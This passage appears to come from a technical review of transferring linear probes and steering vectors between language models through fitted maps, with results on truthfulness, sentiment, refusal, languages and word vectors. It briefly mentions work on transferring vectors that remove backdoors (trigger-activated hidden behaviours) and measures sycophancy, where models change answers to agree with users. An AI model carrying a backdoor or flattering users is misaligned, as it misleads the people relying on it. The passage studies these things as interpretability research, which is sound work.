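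Most of the models that Alpman and Altun tested have thousands of dimensions, so an unrestricted linear map would fit their 600 anchors perfectly even if the models had nothing in common. A map should therefore be judged by how well it predicts texts it was not fitted on. Alpman and Altun set aside 1,000 anchors for this purpose when they tested fits on up to 20,000. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48 to 70% of the variance in the target model's activations on new neutral texts, but only 13 to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment.

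If a map overfits neutral text, researchers are more likely to miss a real correspondence than to find a false one. A map that has memorised its anchors sends other directions to more or less arbitrary places, and an arbitrary direction makes a poor probe. A false success is more likely when the anchors contain the contrast the researchers want to transfer.

Suppose researchers use the 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts from the refusal recipe as anchors, and the map fits all 256 exactly. Because the map is linear, it sends the source's average on each set of prompts to the target's average on that set, and so it sends the source's difference in means to the target's. The transfer then only rediscovers the target's native vector, and retention is 100% even if the two models represent harm in completely unrelated ways.

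Leaving out the labels is not enough to prevent this, because the fit never uses them. A heavy ridge penalty and the rotation that Bosco and Srinivasan used both reduce the problem without removing it.

### What model stitching has shown about flexible maps

Researchers who study image classifiers have examined this problem in more detail with a method called model stitching. They train a small layer that takes activations from the first part of one frozen network and feeds them, transformed, into the last part of another. If the combination performs about as well as the second network alone, researchers commonly interpret this to mean that the two networks represent similar information.

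There are two main ways to train the connecting layer, T. Direct matching, used for the maps above, minimises the distance between T(x) and y. Task-loss matching minimises the errors in the combined network's final answers, so T(x) need not resemble y.

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, used task-loss matching to connect every block of each of 16 small classifiers to every block of the others. They found that a layer could be stitched with high accuracy into almost any earlier layer of the receiving network, however far apart the two were. They had expected each layer to match one or two layers at a similar depth. Untrained networks mostly failed the same test, so the connecting layer was not just solving the task by itself.

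Hernandez and colleagues suggested that the connecting layer might "hack" the receiver by giving it activations that are unlike its usual ones but still lead to the right answer. They compared these activations with the expected ones, but the differences were too small and inconsistent to confirm the idea. Alternatively, later layers may keep all the information the earlier ones need to choose among ten classes.

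Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence against task-loss matching. They stitched networks to themselves and to networks trained from different random starting points, then checked whether each layer's best match was the layer in the same position. The table gives the share of layers identified correctly when matches are judged by the combined network's accuracy.

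| Test | Task-loss matching | Direct matching |
|---|---|---|
| Same network, ResNet-18 | 64% | 100% |
| Same network, small vision transformer | 24% | 100% |
| Two networks, ResNet-18 | 35% | 66% |
| Two networks, small vision transformer | 10% | 12% |

Balogh and Jelasity started the task-loss training from the direct-matching solution, so the training itself made the results worse. They argue that it pushes activations outside the receiver's normal range, much as Hernandez and colleagues had suspected. Direct matching passed the basic test, but it was barely better than chance at pairing layers between two vision transformers, which are closer in design to language models than ResNets are.

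In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) report the most striking failures. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to recognise grey handwritten digits, then stitched the first into the second and trained the connecting layer on the colour patches. The combined network was 100% accurate, slightly better than the digit network's 99% on digits, even though its inputs contained no digits.

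Stitching can work even when the input doesn't come from another network. Smith and colleagues generated clusters of random noise, one for each class, and stitched them into a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At the later layers, the classifier sorted the noise with 100% accuracy, compared with 76% on real photographs. They also connected an image classifier to a birdsong classifier. At the final layer, the combination sorted images into ten classes with 88% accuracy, while the birdsong network reached 78% on birdsong.

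Smith and colleagues think this works because the activations form well-separated clusters. Accuracy fell when they spread the noise more widely around each cluster's centre. With ten classes, this explanation is a version of the counting argument above. A linear map can generally send ten cluster centres anywhere, so the training labels can pair "red" with "zero" as easily as "zero" with "zero". In another experiment, they trained the connecting layer to make a network label each digit as the next one up, which also worked, especially in later layers.

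Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test that uses image differences to which the first network is insensitive. For each training image, they adjust random noise until it produces almost the same activations in the first network as the original image. They then fit the connecting layer on these substitute images, using the second network's responses to them as the target, and test the combined network on ordinary images.

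If the first network recognises only colour, a substitute for a red zero needs to be red but doesn't need to contain a zero. A second network that looks for shapes responds to the substitute differently, so the fit gets worse and the measured similarity falls. In their experiments, using such substitutes removed misleading matches of the kind Smith and colleagues had found. This would be harder with language models, because text consists of separate tokens that can't be adjusted gradually the way pixels can.

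Athanasiadis and colleagues also criticise direct matching as too strict, because it penalises every difference between T(x) and y, including those that the receiver's later layers ignore. A map between language models could likewise fit held-out data poorly because it predicts unimportant coordinates badly, while still carrying the concept accurately.

### Why maps fitted on neutral text are harder to fool

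The colour patches and clustered noise succeeded because the labels specified where the connecting layer should send each cluster. A map fitted by direct matching on neutral text has no such labels. It has to predict the target's activations on each text from the source's activations on the same text, which works on new texts only if the two sets of activations are related. The map has no opportunity to learn the probe's labels, so that can't explain why a probe works after passing through it.

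Most Wikipedia sentences are true, so a map fitted to them also gets little information about how the models represent the difference between true and false. Sadeghi and Becker's maps predicted activations on truthfulness texts particularly badly, explaining 13 to 26% of the variance. The transferred truth probes still kept at least 81% of the native probes' above-chance performance. It seems unlikely that the map alone produced this result.

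Neutral anchors don't prevent a map from confusing features that always occur together. Suppose the formal anchor texts are exactly the accurate ones, the source model represents only formality, and the target model represents only accuracy. The map will send the formality direction to the accuracy direction, because each feature perfectly predicts the other on those texts. Held-out anchors from the same collection would not expose the mistake. Researchers need anchors in which formality and accuracy vary separately, or test examples in which they conflict.

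A network without training is a useful control here too. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from an untrained network to measure how much the map itself has learned.

Chen and colleagues fitted affine maps directly between the activations of language models of different sizes from the same family, without training on the models' predictions. They then fed the smaller model's mapped activations into the later layers of the larger one and measured how well the combination predicted the next token. Going from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium gave a loss of 3.08 (lower is better), compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. Going from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B gave 3.28, compared with 2.52 and 2.36 for the two models alone. So the larger model can use much of the smaller one's representation, but in Gemma the predictions get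 noticeably worse.

The researchers also mapped activations from the smaller model into the larger model's space and back, which raised the smaller model's loss by less than 1%. This is weaker evidence of shared representations than it seems, because they had trained the two mapping matrices to undo each other, and the round trip never passes through the larger model itself.

A failed transfer is harder to interpret because the map may be inaccurate, so Sadeghi and Becker would not say that any pair of models lacked a shared direction.

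### A test between Llama and Qwen that describes no map

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) reports a failure to transfer probes for moral reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reasoned about ethical scenarios in four steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian deontology, according to how much the text drew on each. Linear probes then predicted this division from the activations.

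Huang and colleagues scored the probes by KL divergence, which measures how far a predicted distribution is from the true one and is 0 for a perfect prediction. They trained probes on one model, tested them on the other at each of 81 layers, and reported the best layer.

| Prediction | KL divergence in Llama | KL divergence in Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Native probe | 0.123 | 0.137 |
| Typical division for each step, ignoring activations | 0.159 | 0.165 |
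| Probe transferred from the other model | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Equal points for every theory | 0.199 | 0.189 |

The transferred probes did worse than a baseline that ignored the activations. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models' representations of ethical theories are mostly specific to each model. But they mention no map between the two models when describing the experiment. Both models have a width of 8,192, so a probe trained on one runs on the other without an error, even though their coordinates don't correspond.

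If they used no map, the result is almost no evidence about whether the models share these representations. The probe in the rotated toy model fails the same test, even though the two models there differ only in their coordinates. The small advantage over the equal division doesn't show that the models share something either. Each probe includes a constant term that can encode the typical division of points, which would help in either model, and the best of 81 layers will look somewhat better than a typical one.

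The probe moved from Qwen to Llama had a divergence 48% higher than that of Llama's native probe, and the probe moved from Llama to Qwen had a divergence 33% higher than that of Qwen's. The two transferred probes scored almost exactly the same, and the percentages differ because Llama's native probe was better than Qwen's. The difference is therefore weak evidence for Huang and colleagues' suggestion that Llama's representations are more general.

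Moving the probes through a map fitted on neutral texts would be easy and more informative. If the map fit held-out data well but the probe still did no better than the baseline, that would be some evidence that the two models represent ethical theories differently.

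## How well transferred probes and steering vectors work

Fitted maps most easily connect different sizes of the same model, which share a tokeniser and usually most of their training data. Chen and colleagues fitted maps for three such pairs, from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 families, on 180,000 samples of general web text. They then used the maps to transfer sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors between models.

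### Dictionaries and probes in larger models

Moving a sparse autoencoder is a demanding test because its dictionary covers thousands of features. Chen and colleagues measured how much of the variance in the activations each dictionary did not reconstruct, and how much the model's prediction loss rose when the reconstruction replaced the real activations.

| Source and target | Unexplained variance, in source | Unexplained variance, in target | Rise in loss, in source | Rise in loss, in target |
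|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 17% | 52% | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 11% | 39% | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 21% | 42% | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The transferred dictionaries do better than random ones but much worse than dictionaries trained on the target model. Part of the loss is unavoidable. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions and Gemma-2-9B's have 3,584, so a dictionary transferred from the smaller model misses at least 1,280 of the larger model's dimensions.

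The transferred dictionaries are still useful as a starting point for training. In the Pythia pair, a dictionary that started from the transferred one needed 30 to 50% less computation to explain about 90% of the variance than one that started from random values. This figure includes the computation used to fit the map but not to train the first dictionary.

Probes lost much less when transferred. On eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and moved to Pythia-160M was about as accurate on average as a native probe. Chen and colleagues also transferred probes that used only 1 to 50 dictionary features. Without retraining, these beat probes on random features in most tasks but did poorly on tasks about code and language. Retraining them on the same features in the target model brought them close to native accuracy, so the features carried the information but the probes' original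 weights no longer suited them.

Some kinds of feature transfer more reliably than others. The researchers sorted features by having a language model rewrite sentences to keep their structure but change their meaning. They called a feature structural if it was active on every version of a sentence, and semantic otherwise. They compared each feature's estimated effect on the next-token prediction before and after transfer. In GPT-2, structural features mostly transferred fairly well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. We therefore can't reliably predict whether a map will transfer a particular concept from how well it does on average.

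### Steering vectors for languages

The clearest example of this unevenness is an experiment on the language of a model's replies. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues computed the difference in means between European Parliament proceedings in that language and the same text in English. They used these differences as vectors to steer Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B on 163 prompts that didn't ask for any particular language. The table shows the percentage of replies in the intended language for eight of the 20. Without steering, the percentage never exceeded 1%.

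| Language | 2B, native vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, native vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Romanian | 40 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

Steering vectors for German transfer almost perfectly both ways between the models, while those for Czech hardly transfer at all. Both models can be steered into Czech with their own vectors, so both have a suitable direction. Chen and colleagues found that transfer worked better for languages that were more common in the web text they drew their anchors from. A map fitted on very little Czech text contains little information about how either model represents Czech. This seems a likelier explanation for the failure than a real difference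 between the models, and refitting the map with more Czech text would test it.

The French result has a different problem: the larger model's own vector worked in only 9% of cases, compared with 69% for the vector from the smaller model. Native vectors also failed in the 9B model for eight other languages, and all nine are next to one another in the paper's alphabetical list, so that batch of runs could have had a fault. Whatever the cause, the native vector is a poor benchmark for these languages, so the retention of over 700% for French doesn't mean much.

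Chen and colleagues scored each transfer by dividing the transferred vector's success rate by the native vector's and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. The scores clustered at the two ends. But in the 9B model, the transferred vector for Romanian produced one Romanian reply in 163 and the native vector produced none, which this rule counts as a perfect transfer. Some of the apparent successes are therefore cases in which neither vector worked.

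Transfer was weaker for vectors that make the chat versions of these models follow formatting instructions. No transferred vector did better than the native one, and transfer from the small model to the large one was generally poor. The researchers computed these vectors at the end of the prompt, near the chat template's special tokens. They suspect the map never learned to translate the activations there, because those tokens don't occur in ordinary web text. The vectors were also noisy, since some instructions had only about ten pairs of examples.

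### From small models to large ones

Lee and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B with vectors transferred from the 1B and 3B versions through a map fitted on token vectors instead of activations. They tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and a preference for short-term rewards, by measuring how likely the model was to choose the answer that showed the behaviour. In most cases, the transferred vector's effect changed with its strength in much the same way as the native vector's. They also subtracted toxicity vectors in GPT-2 on 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. Vectors from other sizes of GPT-2 mostly reduced toxicity about as much as native ones.

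They compared the transferred vectors with native vectors and with no steering, but not with random vectors of the same length, so it is unclear how much effect a random vector would have had. But they also checked which tokens' vectors were closest to the transferred ones. The tokens nearest the reversed short-term-reward vector included "wait" in the 3B model, in the 8B model, and after transfer from one to the other. This is some evidence that the vector kept its meaning.

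They did not steer Gemma 2, where the arrangement of tokens matched less well across sizes. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) did test transfer from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, using an affine map between activations. They fitted the map on ten million tokens of general text for the base models, and on a mixture of general text and chat for the instruction-tuned ones.

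A transferred refusal vector changed refusal rates about as much as a native one, whichever of the two models it came from, though the test used only 15 responses at each strength. Steering was also tested on 13 sets of multiple-choice questions about attitudes and behaviours, such as openness and narcissism. Each answer's score was the model's preference for one option over the other. The average correlation between scores under the native and transferred vectors ranged from 0.73 to 0.98, depending on the set.

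These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare the scores rather than the changes that steering produced. If the unsteered model scores 5, 1 and −3 on three questions and neither vector has any effect, the scores under the two vectors are identical and their correlation is 1. Subtracting the unsteered scores first and including a random vector for comparison would be more informative.

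Bello and colleagues also describe adding the map's constant term to each steering vector. A steering vector is a change in activations, so the constant should cancel. Adding it gives every transferred vector the same extra component, whatever the behaviour. They also used layer 20 in both models, which is about three-quarters of the way through the smaller model but only halfway through the larger one. Chen and colleagues had paired layers at similar depths in the same two models. Fixing these problems might improve the transfer.

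Another argument in the same paper doesn't support its conclusion. Bello and colleagues took sparse autoencoders for the two models, each with 16,384 features, and used a linear map to predict the smaller model's feature vectors from the larger model's. The total error was about 114, much lower than for random matrices, and they concluded that the two dictionaries of features are nearly linearly related. But if each feature vector has length 1, as is usual for these dictionaries, the matrix being predicted has norm √16,384 = 128. An error of 114 then leaves (114/128)² = 79% of the variance unexplained. A fit with 3,584 unrelated predictors would explain 3,584/16,384 = 22% by chance and leave 78%, so the larger model's dictionary predicts the smaller's no better than an unrelated one would. This is expected because separately trained dictionaries list their features in different orders. The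 random matrices probably did worse mainly because their entries were larger.

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues make the widest claims in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*. They transferred vectors for refusal and for removing backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a trigger), report success in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and suggest using small models to align larger ones. According to Bello and colleagues, Oozeer's group mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder as the map and trained it on the same data as the steering vectors, while their results with affine maps were mixed or negative. Such a map may simply learn the target model's own direction, so the work is good evidence that translation is practical but weaker evidence that the models arrange these concepts in the same way.

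### Truthfulness and sentiment in three families

Sadeghi and Becker made the most careful comparison across model families. They moved probes and steering vectors between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B through maps fitted on Wikipedia text. They tested two concepts on each of the six ordered pairs of source and target models, which gave 12 probe transfers and 12 steering vector transfers.

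The truthfulness test used the questions and answers in TruthfulQA. Steering was meant to raise the probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. The sentiment test used restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, and measured whether steering made positive words more likely than negative ones after "Overall, the experience was". Each steering vector was the difference between the two classes' mean activations. The probes were adjusted for how much the activations vary within each class, which makes them more accurate.

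Across the 12 cases, the transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the native probes' above-chance performance, and the transferred steering vectors kept 44 to 93% of the native vectors' effect. The probe kept a larger share than the steering vector in every case except sentiment from Llama to Qwen, where the probe kept 89% and the steering vector 93%.

Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker defined strong sharing as retention of at least 80% and weak sharing as retention below 50%. By these criteria, sharing was strong for both the probe and the steering vector in two cases, sentiment from Llama to Qwen and from Gemma to Qwen. In a third case, truthfulness from Llama to Gemma, sharing was strong for the probe but weak for the steering vector. The other nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because steering retention was between 50 and 80%. The researchers therefore describe the difference between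 probes and steering as a tendency. The 12 cases also come from only three models, so anything unusual about one model affects eight of the cases.

The experiment could hardly have shown that two models shared neither, because that conclusion required the map to fit the concept texts at least 80% as well as it fit neutral text, and the best map reached only 67%.

A third concept gave a larger difference. The researchers asked each model 4,000 factual questions, allowing "I don't know" as an answer, and found a direction that separated questions it never answered correctly in six attempts from those it did. Steering along this direction should make the model answer "I don't know" more often. The next table shows the increase in these answers, in percentage points, on questions where the model had given a wrong answer that it didn't repeat consistently. The random vector had the same side effects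 on unrelated text.

| Source and target | Probe retention | Gain, native vector | Gain, transferred vector | Gain, random vector | Steering retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 92% | 30 | 12 | 9 | 40% |
| Llama to Gemma | 92% | 18 | 10 | 1 | 57% |
| Qwen to Llama | 89% | 44 | 13 | 7 | 30% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 91% | 18 | 7 | 1 | 40% |
| Gemma to Llama | 95% | 44 | 14 | 7 | 32% |
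| Gemma to Qwen | 96% | 30 | 24 | 9 | 79% |

The probe figures are corrected for chance, but the steering figures are not. Subtracting the random vector's gain from the gains of both the transferred and native vectors lowers steering retention to 14% for Llama to Qwen, 71% for Gemma to Qwen, and 17% and 20% for the two transfers into Llama. Most of the transferred vectors steer better than a random one, but some only slightly.

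### How much of the gap between reading and steering is real

Part of the gap arises because a probe with an AUROC near 1 can lose much of its separation between the two classes without losing much AUROC. If the scores follow normal curves, a native probe with an AUROC of 0.97 separates the classes by about 2.66 standard deviations. A transferred probe that loses a third of that separation still has an AUROC of about 0.895, which is 84% of the native probe's above-chance score. If the native probe had an AUROC of only 0.75, losing a third of the separation would leave the transferred probe with 69%.

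Sadeghi and Becker therefore recalculated retention from the separation. For truthfulness and sentiment, it fell from 81–91% to 65–79%, which was still higher than steering retention in all six truthfulness cases but in only three of the six sentiment cases. For "I don't know", it was 82–92%, well above the steering figures. The ceiling could therefore explain much of the gap for sentiment, but not the gaps for truthfulness and "I don't know".

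The same error in direction should also reduce steering performance more than probe performance. A probe is barely affected by a component along which the activations hardly vary, while a steering vector pushes the model along every component it has. Suppose the correct direction is (1,0), but the transferred probe and steering vector both point along (0.6,0.8). Within each class, the activations have a standard deviation of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.1 along the second. The transferred probe's scores place the classes only 0.6 times as far apart as the native probe's do, but their standard deviation within each class also falls, from 1 to √(0.36 + 0.0064) ≈ 0.605. Measured in standard deviations, the transferred probe therefore keeps 99% of the native probe's separation. If the target behaviour depends only on the first coordinate, the transferred steering vector has 60% of the effect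 of a correct vector of the same length. It also pushes the activations 0.8 units along the second coordinate, which may cause side effects that limit how strongly we can steer.

The error in such a case could come from the map. The researchers acknowledge that the maps may have caused some of the steering loss, since they fitted the concept texts less well than neutral ones. The results for individual pairs don't establish whether they did.

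| Source and target | Variance explained, truthfulness texts | Steering retention, truthfulness | Variance explained, sentiment texts | Steering retention, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 16% | 64% | 33% | 93% |
| Llama to Gemma | 26% | 44% | 47% | 72% |
| Qwen to Llama | 14% | 54% | 24% | 65% |
| Qwen to Gemma | 25% | 53% | 37% | 70% |
| Gemma to Llama | 15% | 62% | 23% | 70% |
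| Gemma to Qwen | 13% | 69% | 28% | 81% |

The maps fit the sentiment texts better, and the sentiment vectors kept more of their effect, as we would expect if errors in the maps caused the loss. Within each concept, though, vectors didn't keep more of their effect when the map fit better. For truthfulness, the vectors that kept the least were transferred through the two best-fitting maps, both into Gemma. This may be because variance explained is a poor measure of a map's quality in Gemma. If a few coordinates with very large values make up most of the variance, a map can predict them well and still distort the concept.

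The choice of steering vector also affects how closely transferred and native directions appear to match. In Gemma, the difference-in-means vector for sentiment is a poor probe, with an AUROC of 0.63, which suggests that much of its length is unrelated to sentiment. The vectors transferred from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with it, yet they steered Gemma 72% and 70% as strongly as its own vector did. Adjusting the directions in both models for variation within each class raised the cosines between transferred and native directions to as much as 0.64.

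### Facts and word vectors across languages and images

In all these experiments, the models had learned from similar text, mostly in English. The experiment with monolingual models in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* is a harder test, because overlapping training text is much less likely to explain its success. However, the orthogonal map in that experiment transferred the content of particular facts, not a general direction such as truth.

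Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, moved vectors for words between language models and then into models that process images. They obtained the vectors without any example texts. For each word, they started from its unembedding vector u, which gives the word's score at the final layer, and worked backwards to find the change at an earlier layer that would most increase this score. The resulting vector is Jᵀu, where J is the average effect of a small change at the earlier layer on the final activation.

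One study paired the steering vectors for the same word in two language models and fitted a rotation from one model's vectors to the other's on 6,000 words. It tested the rotation on 300 other words with different stems, in 56 ordered pairs of models from different families. Steering a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely than "carburettor", so the study compared how the rotated vector and the target model's own vector affected about 2,500 other words. At the middle layers, these side effects had a rank correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.85 for an unrestricted linear map and zero or less for a rotation fitted on shuffled word pairs.

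Some of this similarity comes from the vocabulary alone. A linear map fitted on the unembedding vectors, ignoring the layers in between, reached 0.68. In another test, Murphy and Brostow measured how similarly the models arrange words relative to one another, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The late layers scored 0.78. With random layers in place of the trained ones, but the same trained unembedding vectors, the score was still 0.57. So training the layers makes the models more similar, but much of the similarity doesn't depend on it.

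The researchers tested the transfers into image models on words and objects they had left out of the fit. In Qwen3-VL-2B, which answers questions about images, they subtracted the vector for the real object from the vector for a new one and added the result to the part of the model that processes the picture. In SDXL, which generates images, they added the result to the representation of the prompt. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model named or drew the new object.

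| Vector | Qwen3-VL, whole photo | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Native | 99% | 89% |
| From language models, by rotation | 87% | 55% |
| From language models, by linear map | 84% | 66% |
| From word statistics, by rotation | 51% | 43% |

The last row is a control that uses GloVe vectors, which come from counts of which words occur near each other in text. They were about half as successful as the native vectors in both models. Shuffled controls almost never worked. Much of the transfer may therefore depend on relations between words that simple statistics capture, although the language models' vectors clearly add something.

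The effect in Qwen3-VL was also specific to the part of the image the researchers changed. They showed the model two dogs side by side and added the vector for another animal or object to one half. In 92% of tests, the model reported the new object only in that half.

Both image models were trained on captioned pictures, so the captions could explain why they match language models. Murphy and Brostow therefore also used 19 image classifiers trained without text, only to sort photographs into 1,000 numbered categories. A rotated word vector raised the score of the right category by 3.10 nats relative to the others, which multiplies its odds by about 20, while a shuffled rotation raised it by 0.06. Transfer in the opposite direction worked about as well. This is the best evidence here that models can learn similar relations between concepts from entirely different data.

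However, the native vectors raised the score by 13.5 nats, so the rotated ones had only 23% of their effect. About two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories. The right category had a larger increase than its close relatives in 47% of cases, compared with 29% expected by chance. The rotated vectors seem to carry the general kind of object better than the exact one. The paper emphasises that a rotation does 84% as well as an unrestricted linear map, which supports its claim about the form of the map. But the comparison with the native vectors better measures how much the models share.

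### What a failed transfer can mean

A failed transfer has several possible explanations. The most obvious is that the target model doesn't represent the concept, or represents it differently, but most of the others are easier to test.

A transferred steering vector may fail because the target model doesn't use the direction at the layer where researchers add it. Sadeghi and Becker tested native directions for truthfulness at ten depths in Llama. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.96 at layer 14 and 0.94 at layer 28, but the steering effect of the difference-in-means vector fell from 0.33 to 0.01. Even a perfect transfer into layer 28 would therefore have appeared to fail when tested by steering. Researchers can check for this problem by steering with a native vector at the same layer. If that also fails, the experiment can't show whether the models share the direction.

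Mismatched layers can also make a transfer fail. The source layer may hold information that the target model computes only after the chosen layer, or has already used before it. Researchers can try several target layers, as long as they choose among them using examples that are not in the final test.

A transferred steering vector may also have the wrong strength, because activation vectors are much longer in some models than in others. Testing a range of strengths in the target model would reveal this.

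A poor map is harder to rule out. The language vectors show that a map can work almost perfectly for one concept and fail for another that both models represent, probably because the anchor texts contained too little of it. So researchers need to check the map's fit on texts about the concept as well as on general text, and test whether it transfers other concepts that are about equally common in the anchor texts. For a steering vector, it also helps to transfer a probe for the same concept. If the probe works and the vector doesn't, the target model probably has the information, and the problem is more likely to be the layer, the strength or an error in the map that affects only steering.

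To show that two models represent a concept differently, researchers would need a native direction for the concept that works in each model, and a map that predicts the target's activations well on texts about the concept. They would also need to find that transfer fails across a range of layers and steering strengths. None of the failures described here meets all these conditions.

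## Comparing the transferred direction with the one found afresh

Combining the two procedures gives a stronger test than either does alone. Researchers run the recipe separately in both models, use a map fitted without concept labels to carry the source's direction into the target, and compare it with the direction found there. Both vectors are then in the target's coordinates, so the cosine between them is meaningful. Researchers can also compare how well the two vectors work as probes or steering vectors.

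If the recipe works in the source model, there are four possible outcomes. Chen and colleagues saw all four when they steered Gemma-2-9B into different languages. The percentages are the shares of replies in the intended language with the native vector and with the one transferred from Gemma-2-2B.

| Recipe in the target | Transfer | Example | What the outcome supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | German, 85% and 83% | The map takes the source's direction to one that does the same job in the target |
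| Works | Fails | Czech, 55% and 0% | The target has a usable direction, but it doesn't match the source's, or else the map, layer or strength was wrong |
| Fails | Works | French, 9% and 69% | The target has a usable direction that the recipe missed |
| Fails | Fails | Romanian, 0% and 1% | Very little: the target may lack a usable direction, or both methods may have failed |

Rediscovery gives similar results for German and Czech, and transfer gives similar results for German and French, so we need both tests to distinguish German from the other two. Even for German, the transferred and rediscovered vectors may point in different directions despite their similar success rates, so we also need to measure the angle between them.

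### Probes in six models

Alpman and Altun made both comparisons for probes, using Qwen3-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, two Gemma 4 models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model served as a source for the other five, which gives 30 ordered pairs. For each pair, they fitted a Procrustes rotation on 600 sentences from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages.

They concentrated on four tasks. Two were separating harmful requests from harmless ones, first in a dataset from Anthropic and then in XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound alarming. The other two were telling true answers from false ones in TruthfulQA and hard problems from easy ones in MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems. The table shows median results for difference-in-means probes in the 12 pairs they tested first. The last column gives retention in the 18 pairs they added later.

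| Task | Native AUROC | Transferred AUROC | Retention | Retention, later pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic requests | 0.980 | 0.978 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| XSTest | 0.976 | 0.970 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.873 | 0.824 | 85.6% | 86.6% |
| MATH-500 | 0.787 | 0.776 | 94.6% | 94.4% |

High retention is easier on some tasks than others. On XSTest, a native probe trained on only four labelled examples did as well as the transferred one, so a rough direction is enough there. The native probe needed about 20 examples to match the transferred one on the Anthropic requests and on TruthfulQA, and 57 on MATH-500.

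Retention also depends on which native probe we compare with. On TruthfulQA, the transferred probe kept 86% of the native difference-in-means probe's above-chance performance, but only 74% of the native logistic regression probe's, because logistic regression was the better native probe.

Alpman and Altun found other cases in which a better native probe transferred worse. They trained a probe that corrects for how much activations vary within each class, and increased its training set from 30 TruthfulQA examples to 300. Its native AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.89, but its AUROC after transfer fell from 0.72 to 0.62. With more examples, the probe seems to have learned to use directions specific to the source model. Directions along which the source's activations varied a lot generally had closer counterparts in the target than directions along which they varied little. The difference in means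 relies less on the low-variance directions, which may be why it transferred best.

### When the models themselves behave differently

In those four tasks, the correct label depends only on the text, but for sycophancy it also depends on the model. Alpman and Altun labelled a prompt positive if the model changed its answer to agree with the user's stated opinion, so a prompt could be positive for one model and negative for another. Across four models, pairs agreed on 78% of the 300 test prompts. Difference-in-means probes had an AUROC of 0.78 when native and 0.71 when transferred. Logistic regression probes had an AUROC of 0.82 when native and 0.62 when transferred.

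To find out how much of the loss came from the models' different behaviour, they kept each source probe in its own model but scored it against the target's labels. Since the probe wasn't transferred, any loss here must come from differences between the two models' labels.

| Difference-in-means probe | All prompts | Opinion against both models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Source probe in the source, source's labels | 0.781 | 0.913 |
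| Source probe in the source, target's labels | 0.758 | 0.800 |
| Transferred probe in the target, target's labels | 0.707 | 0.798 |

Across all the prompts, different labels account for 31% of the loss and the transfer for 69%. Among prompts where the user's opinion went against both models' own answers, the labels account for 98%. These shares are imprecise because the prompts came from only 32 claims, and the confidence interval for the loss due to labels across all the prompts includes zero.

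Even a perfect map would lose some performance here, because it would transfer a direction that predicts the source model's behaviour. Refusal directions would have the same problem if researchers labelled prompts by whether each model refused them, but the standard method avoids it by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones.

### Maps that fit better and transfer worse

Alpman and Altun found that a map can predict the target's activations better than the rotation does but transfer probes worse. They fitted the rotation and several more flexible maps, including ridge regression and small neural networks, on up to 20,000 sentences. With 20,000, ridge regression explained 66% of the variance in activations on new sentences, compared with 41% for the rotation after rescaling. But probes transferred by the rotation had an AUROC of 0.89 across the four tasks, compared with 0.87 for ridge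 regression. None of the flexible maps transferred probes better than the rotation with any number of anchors.

Their explanation is that a probe can depend on directions that contribute little to the fit. The strongest quarter of directions held about 97% of the variance in the anchor activations, but 20% of the native TruthfulQA probe's squared length and 40% of the native MATH-500 probe's lay outside that quarter. Ridge regression shrinks directions along which the anchors hardly vary, and here it kept about 88% of the strength of directions in the strongest quarter and 12% in the weakest quarter.

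For example, suppose the right probe is (0.8, 0.6), and the anchors vary a lot along the first coordinate but very little along the second. Ridge regression shrinks the second coordinate much more than the first, so it might give (0.70, 0.07), which almost ignores the second coordinate. A rotation does no such shrinking. With 20,000 anchors, the average cosine between transferred and native probes was 0.43 for the rotation and 0.09 for ridge regression.

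This advantage may not be general. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, ridge maps did about as well as rotations in ten of twelve cases and better in the other two. Still, the result suggests that we can't use fit on new texts to predict which of two maps will carry a particular concept better, although testing a map on new texts can reveal that it has memorised its anchors.

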